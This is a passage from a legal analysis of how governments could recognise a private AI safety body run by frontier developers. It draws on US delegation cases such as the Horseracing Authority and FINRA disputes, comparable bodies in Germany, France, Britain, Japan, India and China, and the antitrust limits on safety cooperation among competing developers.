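| Appeals court | Before the Supreme Court's order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Struck down the enforcement powers, July 2024 | Struck them down again, 11 June 2026 |
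| Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three neighbouring or nearby states | Upheld them, March 2023 | Upheld them again, 17 December 2025 |
| Eighth Circuit, from Arkansas to the Dakotas | Upheld them, September 2024 | No new decision as of July 2026 |

The Authority can investigate, demand records, search stables, bring charges, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. Its supporters point out that a judge and then the FTC can decide afresh whether a penalty was right. Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, considered that review too late because the Authority would already have searched, charged and fined the person. He argued by comparison that if a city let private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

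His examples from real cases are stronger than the comparison. The Authority fined one trainer $55,000 and banned her for four years. She appealed but then settled, so the FTC never decided whether the penalty was right. A veterinarian forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and suspended him for 14 months. A judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal. When the Authority sues for an injunction, the statute gives the FTC no role before or after.

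The Sixth Circuit relied partly on the FTC's power to review penalties. It also reasoned that the FTC could control enforcement through its power over the rules, for instance by forbidding overbroad demands for records. The court therefore rejected a challenge to the statute as a whole but left open challenges to how it is applied in particular cases. Duncan replied that Congress had given these enforcement powers to the Authority, so the FTC could not take them back by rule.

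Duncan has the better argument on injunctions, because the FTC controls them only if it may add a step that Congress left out. His objection to investigations is less convincing, since a subpoena does little lasting harm if an official or a court can promptly cancel it. *Consumers' Research* does not settle either point, because the FCC's administrator never had to enforce anything.

Duncan also explained why FINRA's position differs. The SEC can step in itself, remove directors or revoke registration, and only the SEC can sue in court to enforce the securities statute. The FTC has no comparable powers. But Duncan declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional, and he noted that the older decisions in its favour dealt only with its rules. FINRA's enforcement powers are therefore less secure than their long history suggests.

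The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority can keep working in that circuit, except in Louisiana, where a separate order stops it. Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision. The docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that they filed their petition in May and that the Authority completed its response on 28 August. Anyone writing an AI statute before the justices resolve the matter should assume that the Fifth Circuit is right. Requiring an official's approval before a search, a penalty or a lawsuit would satisfy both courts and take far less work than rebuilding the system later.

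### Too private or too public

A body can also lose in court by showing so much public control that it counts as part of the government. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* calls Alpine's case a dilemma with "no comfortable answer". If FINRA is private, it may hold too much government power. If it is part of the government, the Appointments Clause applies to its senior officials. The President would have to appoint the most senior with the Senate's consent, and the rest would have to be appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department. FINRA and the Horseracing Authority choose their own directors, so neither would meet these requirements.

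Calling a body private in a statute does not settle whether it is part of the government for constitutional purposes. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government for those purposes. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In Duncan's view, the Horseracing Authority differed on all three counts. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the statute, they set it up as a private association, and the government appoints none of its board.

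The Cato Institute objects to this test, arguing that people who hold lasting positions with significant federal power are officers, whoever owns the organisation. Otherwise, it argues, Congress could avoid the Constitution by handing power to a company. Duncan answers that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this. His answer is reasonable if courts apply the doctrine strictly, as he does, but less so if they accept public control that is mostly formal.

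Public control over appointments has opposite effects under the two tests. The FCC's power to appoint its administrator's board helped show that the administrator was subordinate, but the power to appoint most of a board also helps show that a body is public. The Court nonetheless analysed the FCC's administrator as a private company. Nobody knows exactly how many public appointees a body can have before it becomes part of the government. If the five developers incorporate their association themselves and give public appointees a minority of the seats, it will probably count as private.

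### When a fine may need a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to fine someone for securities fraud, because such a claim closely resembles an ordinary lawsuit for deceit and the defendant therefore has a right to a jury in federal court. FINRA also uses its own hearing officers, and people it accuses have started to demand juries. FINRA's enforcement lawyers opposed one such demand in April 2026 (*OHO Order 26-13*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit has taken up the question of FINRA's penalties in *Smith v. SEC*, but only the Supreme Court can settle it for the whole country.

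*Jarkesy* probably matters less for exclusion from an industry than for fines. Troutman Pepper Locke's *DC Federal District Court Confirms Jarkesy Does Not Bar SEC From Seeking* (2026) describes a ruling that the SEC may still use its own procedure to bar people from the industry after a court has issued an injunction against them.

Whether a developer has a right to a jury also depends on the kind of wrongdoing. *Jarkesy* left in place a 1977 decision that lets the federal government fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules that had no close equivalent in older law. A fine for skipping a required model test looks fairly similar, but lying to customers about the test results looks more like fraud, so a developer fined for that would have a better claim to a jury.

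A safety body might argue that its members gave up their right to a jury when they joined. Racing participants must agree to the Authority's procedures to compete, but courts have yet to decide whether that agreement is knowing and voluntary. In October 2026, a Florida trainer asked a federal court to cancel his doping penalties, partly because he had no jury (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*).

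### A supervising agency that answers to the President

All these safeguards depend on a supervising agency, and the President has recently gained more control over such agencies. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not stop the President from dismissing FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court voted six to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. Congress had relied on that precedent when it created many other independent agencies.

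DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the ruling lets the President dismiss the heads of most independent regulators. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a separate case the same day. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that some offices may not involve executive power, but his examples were the Federal Reserve and the federal courts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An agency that approves safety rules and reviews fines would be unlikely to count as one of these offices.

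*Slaughter* does not weaken the FTC's legal power over the Horseracing Authority, so it should not make the Authority any less subordinate. But developers who accepted an agency's control would in effect be accepting the President's, because a President who wanted to help one AI company or punish another could dismiss commissioners who refused to go along. Congress can reduce this risk by stating in the statute what the agency must consider, requiring it to explain its decisions in writing, and giving affected companies a quick route to court.

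After *Slaughter*, challengers can also argue that if the President must be able to dismiss an FTC commissioner, a private director with similar power should not answer only to fellow directors. Only a two-thirds vote of the Horseracing Authority's board can remove one of its members. *Slaughter* did not concern private bodies, so courts may reject the comparison, but the decision strengthens the case for giving the supervising agency the power to remove directors, as the SEC has at FINRA.

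### What each function appears to need

These cases concern powers that Congress grants. When a state recognises an AI body, most of the limits on delegation come from its own constitution, and some state courts enforce them strictly. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the power of a cotton growers' foundation to charge farmers for pest control. The federal right to a jury in civil cases does not apply in state courts, but most state constitutions have their own. Federal due process requirements apply to states too, so a state cannot safely let competitors judge one another.

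The power to block a product is the hardest to assign, because none of these cases involved it. The closest comparison is Alpine's expulsion, because a developer that cannot release its main model may also lose its business before it wins an appeal. In the safest design, the body's engineers run the tests and recommend a block, but a public official issues the order, within hours if necessary. The checklist below is for a federal statute.

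| Function | Public control it appears to need | Settled or contested |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing voluntary tests | None | Settled |
| Writing tests that companies must use | An agency that can approve, reject and change them | Largely settled; courts have not fixed how closely the agency must look |
| Auditing companies that freely agree to it | None | Settled, unless companies must agree in order to do business |
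| Forcing a company to open its records or models | An agency's approval beforehand, to be safe | Contested: the Fifth Circuit objects to control that comes only afterwards, and the Sixth accepts it |
| Fining a company | A full agency review, preferably before the fine takes effect, and perhaps a jury if the charge resembles fraud | Contested on both timing and juries |
| Expelling a company from the industry | A full agency review before the expulsion takes effect | The D.C. Circuit's preliminary ruling supports this; no final ruling |
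| Blocking a product | A public official's order, on the body's recommendation | Untested |
| Suing for an injunction | An agency that brings the case or can stop it | Contested between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits |

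## Recognition in Germany, France, Britain, Japan, India and China

The American disputes over FINRA and horse racing are about how much control a public agency must keep. Other countries sometimes require less control than an American judge might expect. Britain lets a private panel write binding takeover rules that no minister approves, and a German regulator must accept some decisions that it thinks are wrong.

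### Germany: the regulator has to respect a reasonable decision

In German law, giving public authority to a private person or company is called *Beleihung*. The engineers who certify that cars are roadworthy have this authority, as does DAkkS, the national accreditation body, a company that the federal government, the states and industry own together. Within its task, the private party acts as a public authority. People can challenge its decisions in the administrative courts, and the state generally pays if its mistakes injure someone.

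Only a statute can authorise *Beleihung*, so a minister cannot create such a body by letter or contract, and setting one up is slow. A public authority must also supervise the work, and under the constitution, civil servants are expected to do most jobs of this kind. *Beleihung* would still have an advantage for a body that could block an AI model, because a developer or victim harmed by a bad decision could claim against the state instead of a small association with few assets.

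Germany uses a lighter form to protect children from harmful media. The 16 states have a treaty on the subject, and broadcasters and online companies fund self-regulators such as the FSF, for television, and the FSM, for online services. A commission of ten experts, the KJM, decides for the state media regulators whether to recognise such a body. Under section 19 of the treaty, in the text that Thuringia's media regulator publishes as TLM's *JMStV 2025* (2025), the KJM must recognise a body that meets six criteria:

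- its examiners are independent and competent, and some come from social groups that work on protecting young people;
- a large number of companies provide it with adequate resources;
- it has guidelines for its examiners that are likely to protect children effectively in practice;
- its procedural rules cover the scope of its checks, the programmes that broadcasters must submit and the possible penalties, and they let youth welfare organisations ask for a review of its decisions;
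- it hears the company before deciding and gives written reasons;
- it has a complaints office.

The requirement for many funders stops one large company from setting up a regulator for itself. The right of youth welfare organisations to seek a review is rarer and more valuable, because it lets someone other than the regulated company object to a lenient decision. Investors have no such right under FINRA. The list does not oblige a body to admit new members, although a similar list in Germany's general media treaty, the *MStV*, does. An AI body dominated by five large developers would need that condition.

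Suppose a broadcaster submits an episode of a crime series to the FSF, whose examiners clear it for 8 p.m. The KJM later decides that the episode is too violent for 12-year-olds and should air only after 10 p.m. If the broadcaster can show that it submitted the episode and followed the FSF's conditions, the KJM can act only if the FSF exceeded the legal limits of its margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

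German courts apply the same idea to examination grades. A judge checks whether the examiners got the facts wrong, broke their procedure, ignored accepted standards or considered something irrelevant, but does not mark the paper again. The KJM could therefore step in if the FSF's examiners had watched the wrong version of the episode, but not merely because it would have chosen a later hour.

Online companies do not have to submit their content beforehand. If the KJM suspects a member of breaking the rules, it must first refer the case to the member's self-regulator. When the public monitoring office, jugendschutz.net, finds a possible violation by a member, it also notifies the self-regulator, which has a week to open a case. If the self-regulator does nothing, the office informs the KJM. But the KJM can act immediately on the worst content, such as child sexual abuse material or incitement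 to hatred.

A company that belongs to no recognised body deals with the regulator directly and risks a fine of up to €500,000 for most violations. Officials who accuse a company of a violation must tell it that it could join a recognised body and what legal benefits membership would bring. The self-regulators have asked for a larger role. FSK (2023), which rates films, welcomed a plan to let self-regulators assess technical safeguards and wanted them to have the same role for operating systems.

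The German approach gives companies a strong reason to join while letting the regulator correct serious errors. It works because a film examiner's decision can be compared with decades of practice. AI testers have far less practice to draw on, so a court would struggle to tell when an AI body's judgment was unreasonable. A legislature could start by giving the body a narrow margin of discretion and widen it as accepted methods develop.

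### France: approval first, then delegation

French sports federations can receive two levels of recognition. One is approval (*agrément*), which lasts eight years and is renewable. According to French Business Law's *Article L131-8*, to be approved a federation must adopt certain statutes and a disciplinary code that matches an official model, sign a commitment to the principles of the Republic, and be able to help carry out public sports policy. More than one federation can hold approval in the same sport.

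Delegation gives a sports federation public powers. France's sports code, excerpted in the judo federation's *Textes officiels 2024/2025* (FFJudo, 2024), lets the minister delegate each sport to only one approved federation, for a fixed period and under a contract with the state. That federation writes the sport's technical rules, selects the national team and runs the championships that award official titles. It can pass delegated powers to a professional league only through a formal agreement, as French Business Law's *Article L131-14* explains.

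The French sports ministry's *Arrêté du 22 décembre 2025 accordant la délégation* (2025) grants the current delegations, which run until the end of 2029 and cover even model aircraft flying. The minister consulted the national Olympic and Paralympic committees beforehand. Because every delegation expires, the minister can replace a weak federation when its term ends, without having to prove that it deserves to lose its status before then.

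In France, administrative courts can review how a private body uses public powers. In 1974, the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, heard a challenge by sports equipment makers to the table tennis federation's rules for approving balls. It held that a delegated federation performs a public service and that the decisions it makes using its public powers are administrative acts. The manufacturers could therefore challenge the rules even though they did not belong to the federation. A cloud provider or a start-up would want the same right to challenge an AI standards body's rules.

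A competitor suspended by the judo federation normally has to try conciliation through the Olympic committee before asking an administrative court to annul the suspension. If the federation had approval but no delegation, the dispute would usually go to the civil courts, as it would for any private club.

French law promises sports federations independence but also places them under state oversight, which a minister's answer published by the Assemblée nationale says is exercised mainly through approval. The threat of withdrawing approval can be effective. In 2020, the president of the ice sports federation resigned after the sports minister threatened its status over allegations that coaches had sexually abused skaters. A report in the official Vie publique collection describes the federations' legal structure as hard to read and unsuitable.

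The two levels suit a new field fairly well, because a government can approve several AI testing bodies, watch them work and delegate binding powers later. The monopoly that comes with delegation is riskier, because researchers still disagree about how to test a frontier model, whereas judo has settled rules. A single delegated body could keep everyone on a poor method until its term ended.

### Britain: a regulator "without visible means of legal support"

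The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers has policed company takeovers in Britain since 1968, for most of that time without statutory powers. In 1986 it had about a dozen members. Banks, insurers, accountants, the Stock Exchange and other City institutions appointed most of them, and the Bank of England chose the chairman and deputy chairman.

That autumn, two bidders were competing for McCorquodale, a printing company. Datafin, a company formed by some of McCorquodale's managers, made a final offer of 315p a share. The Kuwait Investment Office then bought about 2.4 million shares at 315.5p each and committed them to the rival bidder, Norton Opax. The Office stood to earn about £350,000 in underwriting fees if Norton Opax won and £35,000 if it lost. Datafin complained that the Office and Norton Opax were acting in concert, which would have made the purchase a breach of the Panel's code, but the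 Panel disagreed.

Datafin went to court the next morning. A judge rejected its application, and the Court of Appeal began hearing the case that afternoon. In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the appeal judges held that courts could review the Panel's decisions. Sir John Donaldson, who presided, wrote that the Panel worked "without visible means of legal support" but had a lot of indirect support. The Stock Exchange treated a breach of the code as misconduct and could expel a member for it. The trade department had left detailed takeover rules out of its own regulations because it preferred to rely on the code. The government had in effect made the Panel part of its regulatory system.

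The judges nonetheless left the Panel's decision in place because they found no good ground to interfere. Donaldson added that courts should normally let a takeover continue and consider complaints afterwards, declaring any errors the Panel had made. Otherwise companies would sue to delay a rival's bid. Reviewing an AI body's decisions in this way would protect it from similar tactics, but the review would often come after the harm, as with an appeal against a Samoan village council.

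*Datafin* does not subject every powerful private body to judicial review. In a case reported in 1993, the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of the Aga Khan's filly from a major race. The club controlled British racing, but its power over owners came from contracts, and the government had not made it part of any public system. The five developers' association would probably also escape review until ministers began to rely on it in place of regulation. The outcome is uncertain because the courts now look for a "sufficient public element". In one judgment, quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux*, the court conceded that this test is "very broad, not to say question-begging".

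An EU directive on takeovers later prompted Parliament to give the Takeover Panel a statutory basis. Part 28 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the Panel to make takeover rules, which don't need a minister's approval. Letting a private body make rules without that approval would be very hard to defend under American private nondelegation doctrine. The rules can let the Panel issue binding rulings, stop a person from acting while it investigates, punish breaches and order compensation in some cases. The Panel can also demand documents.

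A company that objects to a ruling can go to the Panel's Hearings Committee and then to an independent Takeover Appeal Board. No one who has sat on the rule-writing committee may sit on either body. If someone still refuses to comply, the Panel can ask a court for an order. No one else can seek an order to stop a breach, and shareholders cannot sue for breach of statutory duty. *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) confirms that several of these provisions are meant to limit litigation. Judicial review remains available, according to the official notes on *Part 28*.

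The Panel first used its power to go to court against David King, chairman of the company that owns Rangers football club. Wedlake Bell's *Court enforces Takeover Panel ruling* (2018) recounts that the Panel wanted him to offer 20p for every share he and his associates did not already control. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reports that the Scottish court saw its task as enforcing the ruling, not reviewing it, and expected to refuse such requests only rarely, for instance after a significant change of circumstances. The judges gave considerable weight to the Panel's two stages of appeal and the independence of the people who hear appeals. An AI body that wants similar respect from judges should strengthen its appeals process before it asks for stronger powers.

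Other governments can rely on the same private expertise. Jersey has appointed the Takeover Panel under its own law, and Britain has extended the relevant part of its Act to the Isle of Man. Several countries could similarly recognise one AI testing body while each keeps its own courts and the power to withdraw recognition.

British law makes it easy to start such a body informally and legislate once it has proved effective. Bankers and brokers need the City's goodwill to work, so they could not risk helping a client who defied the Takeover Panel. An AI body would lack this advantage, because a frontier developer depends on far fewer outsiders, mainly its investors and suppliers of computing power.

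### Japan: certification after a theft

In January 2018, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about ¥58 billion (roughly $530 million at the time) from Coincheck, an exchange in Tokyo. Japan's sixteen registered exchanges responded by setting up the association now called the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association (JVCEA). The Financial Services Agency (FSA) certified it on 24 October, and its first rules took effect the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018).

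The FSA could act within nine months because the law already provided for certified associations. Japanese Law Translation's *Payment Services Act* (2009) has a chapter on them, so officials needed only a suitable applicant. SiliconANGLE's *Japan gives local cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status* (2018) reported that certification let the JVCEA set rules on protecting customers' assets, preventing money laundering and running an exchange. The association monitors and audits its members and consults the public on proposed rules. The FSA supervises the association and can order improvements or cancel its certification.

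An exchange does not have to join the association, but the FSA must refuse to register a non-member unless its internal rules are equivalent to the association's. The association's rules therefore set a minimum for the whole industry, and a newcomer can comply without joining a body run by its competitors. This is one of the best features in any of the six countries, and a legislature could copy it for AI almost unchanged. The FSA needs technical staff to judge whether rules are equivalent.

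A member can dispute the association's penalties mainly through the association's own procedures and the civil courts. If the FSA refuses or cancels an exchange's registration, the exchange can challenge that decision in court under administrative law.

The record since 2018 is mixed. In 2022 the FSA reportedly told the JVCEA that it was writing rules against money laundering much too slowly. In 2024, despite the association's audits, thieves took bitcoin worth about ¥48 billion from DMM Bitcoin, a member. That theft was almost as large as the one at Coincheck. Nobody knows how many thefts the audits have prevented.

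The association's legal position is changing. On 15 July 2026, Japan's parliament moved crypto-assets from the Payment Services Act to the law that governs securities. AsiaOne's *Japan to recognise cryptocurrency as 'financial assets', NHK says* (2026) reports that crypto-assets will face stricter rules, including rules on insider trading. CoinGeek's *Japan reclassifies digital assets as financial instruments* reports that the government's bill would raise the maximum prison sentence for unregistered selling from three years to ten, and that the regulator's proposals left out stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price.

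The JVCEA should keep its role after the change. It already holds recognition under both laws and gained a further certification for stablecoin services in October 2024, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025). It has needed several certifications because Japan grants recognition for a specific legal category of business. AI systems do not fit neatly into such categories. For example, a body certified to check AI in payments would have no authority over the same model when it gave medical advice.

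### India: quick to recognise and quick to abandon

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank, recognises self-regulatory organisations (SROs) under its own policies. Its framework for financial technology companies, published in May 2024, requires an applicant to be a non-profit company that represents the sector. No shareholder may hold 10% or more of the company, and at least a third of the directors must be independent of the industry. The Reserve Bank can send observers to the SRO's board. The SRO writes a code of conduct, monitors its members, helps settle disputes, and can caution, reprimand or expel a member.

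Three associations applied. In August 2024 the Reserve Bank recognised one, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment, whose members mostly work in digital lending. It returned another application and kept the third under examination.

Membership is voluntary, and the SRO's decisions do not bind non-members. The arrangement still has some force because most lending apps work with banks and finance companies that the Reserve Bank licenses. If an app ignores good practice, the Reserve Bank can put pressure on its lending partner. The same framework would be much less effective under an agency that had no such licensees.

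Online gaming shows how little protection this kind of recognition offers. In April 2023 India's information technology ministry amended its rules under an existing statute so that self-regulatory bodies could decide which real-money games were permissible. The rules required the bodies' boards to include people with experience in child rights and in psychology, medicine or consumer education. Industry groups applied, but the ministry never designated any, reportedly because it thought they were too close to the gaming companies.

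In August 2025, India's Parliament banned online games played for money, whether they depended on skill or luck. Companies that had spent two years preparing to regulate themselves lost their main business within days, and some challenged the ban in court. The ministry may well have been right to doubt the applicants, but it would have done better to reject them promptly and publish its reasons, so that other groups could try to meet its objections.

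Indian courts can also supervise private bodies directly. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that High Courts can review the private board that runs Indian cricket, because it performs public functions. A fintech company expelled by a recognised SRO could make a similar argument, but the argument might fail if the court treated the dispute as a contractual one between a voluntary association and its member.

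### China: associations under the Party, settlements backed by courts

A Chinese industry association generally has to register with the civil affairs authorities, who can refuse if a similar association already exists in the area. Since 2015 the government has separated many associations from the ministries that used to manage their staff and money. The Communist Party still leads these associations through party organisations inside them, so separation from a ministry doesn't necessarily make an association politically independent.

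China's main industry body on AI safety is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Several ministries guided its creation in 2017, and a research academy under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. In December 2024 it published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei. The companies promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

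Breaking the commitments carries no legal penalty in itself. A Chinese company would probably take them more seriously than this suggests, because the state bodies behind the alliance can cause it problems in other ways. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a signatory has kept its promises, and an alliance so close to the ministries would find it awkward to criticise a developer that the government favoured.

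Chinese law gives industry bodies a more definite role in settling disputes. Suppose a small company in Shanghai complains that a developer's model exposed its customers' data. A mediation committee set up by an industry association helps the two sides agree on a payment of ¥2 million. Under the People's Mediation Law, in force since 2011, their agreement binds them like a contract. They then have 30 days to jointly ask a court to confirm it.

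The judge checks that both sides agreed freely, that the terms are lawful and clear, and that the settlement does not harm the public or third parties. If the judge confirms the agreement and the developer does not pay, the company can ask the court to enforce it without filing a new lawsuit. If the judge refuses, the two sides can mediate again or litigate.

Both sides must make the application. A developer that regrets the settlement can refuse to join the application, and the company must then sue on the agreement in the ordinary way. The winner of an arbitration, by contrast, does not need the loser's cooperation. Mediation is free under this law and suits disputes where both sides already want to finish quickly. It does not establish whether a model was safe, since the two sides may settle without deciding that.

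### How the six compare

| Institution | Legal basis | Independence from the state | Effect of a decision | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: recognised media self-regulators | Treaty among the 16 states | Companies fund them; the KJM checks the criteria | The regulator cannot act against a member unless the body exceeded its margin of judgment | The body's own review; administrative courts for action by the regulator |
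| France: delegated sports federations | Sports code, ministerial order and a contract | Self-governing, but the minister can end the delegation | Binding on those who take part in official competition | Usually conciliation, then the administrative courts |
| Britain: Takeover Panel | Companies Act 2006; no direct statutory basis before 2006 | High; no minister approves its rules | Binding on everyone in a takeover; courts enforce it | Hearings Committee, Takeover Appeal Board, then limited judicial review |
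| Japan: JVCEA | Payment Services Act and the securities law | Industry-run under close FSA supervision | Binds members; other exchanges need equivalent rules | The association's procedures and the civil courts |
| India: recognised fintech SRO | Reserve Bank policy | Industry-run; the Reserve Bank can send observers | Binds members only | The body's own procedures; perhaps a High Court |
| China: industry mediation committees | People's Mediation Law | Low, because of Party leadership | A settlement that courts can enforce once they confirm it | The court can refuse confirmation; either side can sue over the agreement |

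Bodies with stronger powers are not always under closer state control. The Takeover Panel has some of the strongest powers in the table and also the most freedom from ministers. Its separate appeal bodies and the courts provide much of the oversight that a supervising agency provides in the United States. This arrangement is reasonable where the people affected are companies and shareholders with lawyers, but it would be a poor one for AI because members of the public would have no standing before the appeal bodies.

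### Covering AI without a new statute

Germany, France and Japan would need new legislation to recognise a body for frontier AI as a whole. An AI company could join a German media self-regulator now, but the treaty would protect it only in matters of youth protection.

India could go further in one sector, lending. The Reserve Bank already supervises lenders, so it could ask its recognised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to set standards for AI that decides who gets a loan. China's mediation law needs no change either, since a committee can already mediate a civil dispute about an AI model. However, the committee cannot set rules for companies outside the dispute.

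Britain's approach before 2006 is the most promising for a body that tests frontier models. Ministers could announce that they would rely on the body's tests instead of writing their own rules, and departments could refuse to buy models that had not passed. The more the government relied on the body, the more likely a court would be to review the body's decisions under *Datafin*.

Such a body would still be weaker than the Panel was in 1986. Share dealers then needed a licence, companies needed a stock exchange listing, and competition rules made an allowance for the takeover code. Britain has no licence to withhold from frontier developers. If the government refused to buy an untested model, the developer would lose some government business but could still sell the model to everyone else.

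## Keeping cooperation among competitors within competition law

British competition rules made an allowance for the takeover code. The association of five developers would start without such an allowance, and its members compete for the same customers. In the United States, a customer or rival who proves an antitrust violation can recover three times its loss. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition rules.

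Even a common safety standard can restrain trade if it becomes a ceiling that no member tries to exceed. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical meetings they held with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The three companies agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others.

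The association could restrain trade in other ways. Developers that know one another's training plans have less reason to hurry or cut prices. Customers lose if all five developers delay a better model together. If cloud providers deal only with members, a start-up that the association turns away may have nowhere to train its models.

### A common test and a common release date

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including bare agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that a safety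 justification would then be unlikely to make it lawful.

Suppose the five developers write a common test for whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. They publish the method, let any company use it, and decide separately when to release their models. An antitrust lawyer would find little to object to in this, but would object if they agreed instead that nobody will release a new model before 1 June, because that is an agreement on output.

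Their actual contract falls between the two, because it requires each member to test a model before releasing it. The contract is easier to defend if the test takes a short, known time and outsiders run it, and much harder to defend if members can vote to postpone a rival's test or can raise the pass mark after seeing the rival's results.

American competition law has no general safety defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The five could still argue that a common test helps competition by improving their products and informing buyers. They would struggle to defend a joint slowdown on the grounds that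 a race to release models is dangerous, even though that is the main reason for slowing down and may well be true.

The antitrust risk of sharing information also depends on what competitors share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for exchanging incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques, but treats discussions of capabilities, training investment and release timing as riskier. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to exchange information about attempts to copy their models.

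### How insiders have misused private standards

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut the private wires that connected them to Harold Silver's securities firms in Dallas. The Exchange gave Silver no hearing and would not tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Exchange had violated the Sherman Act. The SEC could not then review such decisions, so antitrust law was the only check on them. Under later rulings, the lack of a hearing no longer makes an exclusion illegal by itself, but offering one is still a sensible precaution.

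The next case involved a safety code for boilers, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes and many states and cities have written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and Hydrolevel sold a competing version. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the subject. He and the committee's chairman worked on a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman wrote a reply implying that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

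In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law after volunteers on one of its committees misused its safety code against a competitor of one volunteer's employer. The society was liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. An AI safety body would run the same risk if it let one developer's employee rule on whether another developer's model met its standard.

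Competitors can also misuse voting rules. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private fire-safety code that governments routinely adopted. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, could not claim the immunity that protects lobbying, because it had helped decide the content of a private standard.

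Rivals may, however, jointly ask a government to impose a rule. The five developers could lobby Congress together for a law that slowed them all down, even if they could not lawfully agree among themselves to the same slowdown.

### When government involvement gives immunity

The Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about California's limits on raisin sales, that the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private parties can share this immunity if the state has clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what they do. California failed the supervision requirement in that case because it enforced prices set by wine producers without reviewing them.

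In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Six of the dental board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. The Court held that a board needs active supervision if people working in the market it regulates control it. Active supervision has four elements:

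- the supervisor reviews the substance of the decision, not merely the procedure that produced it;
- the supervisor can veto or modify particular decisions so that they accord with state policy;
- the supervisor actually decides, because the mere potential for supervision is not enough;
- the supervisor does not itself take part in the market.

The supervisor need not be involved every day, but relying on its silence is risky. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), title insurers filed joint rates that took effect unless the state objected within a set time. The Supreme Court found no active supervision where officials had not checked the rates. This requirement is stricter than the constitutional test for delegation, which an agency can sometimes meet by staying silent. A statute that treats silence as approval could therefore survive a constitutional challenge and still leave the private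 body open to an antitrust suit.

A state's initial approval of a body does not exempt the body's later decisions from competition law. If California designated an independent verification organization (IVO), an AI auditor under its new law, the designation alone would not protect an agreement among developers to use the IVO's tests to exclude a rival. A state official would also have to review that restriction.

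Immunity based on federal approval depends on what Congress has enacted, though courts sometimes infer an exemption from a regulatory statute. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the stock exchanges' fixed commissions were exempt because the SEC had power over them and had used it. Encouragement from officials is not enough. When oil companies pointed out in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, the Court answered that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity.

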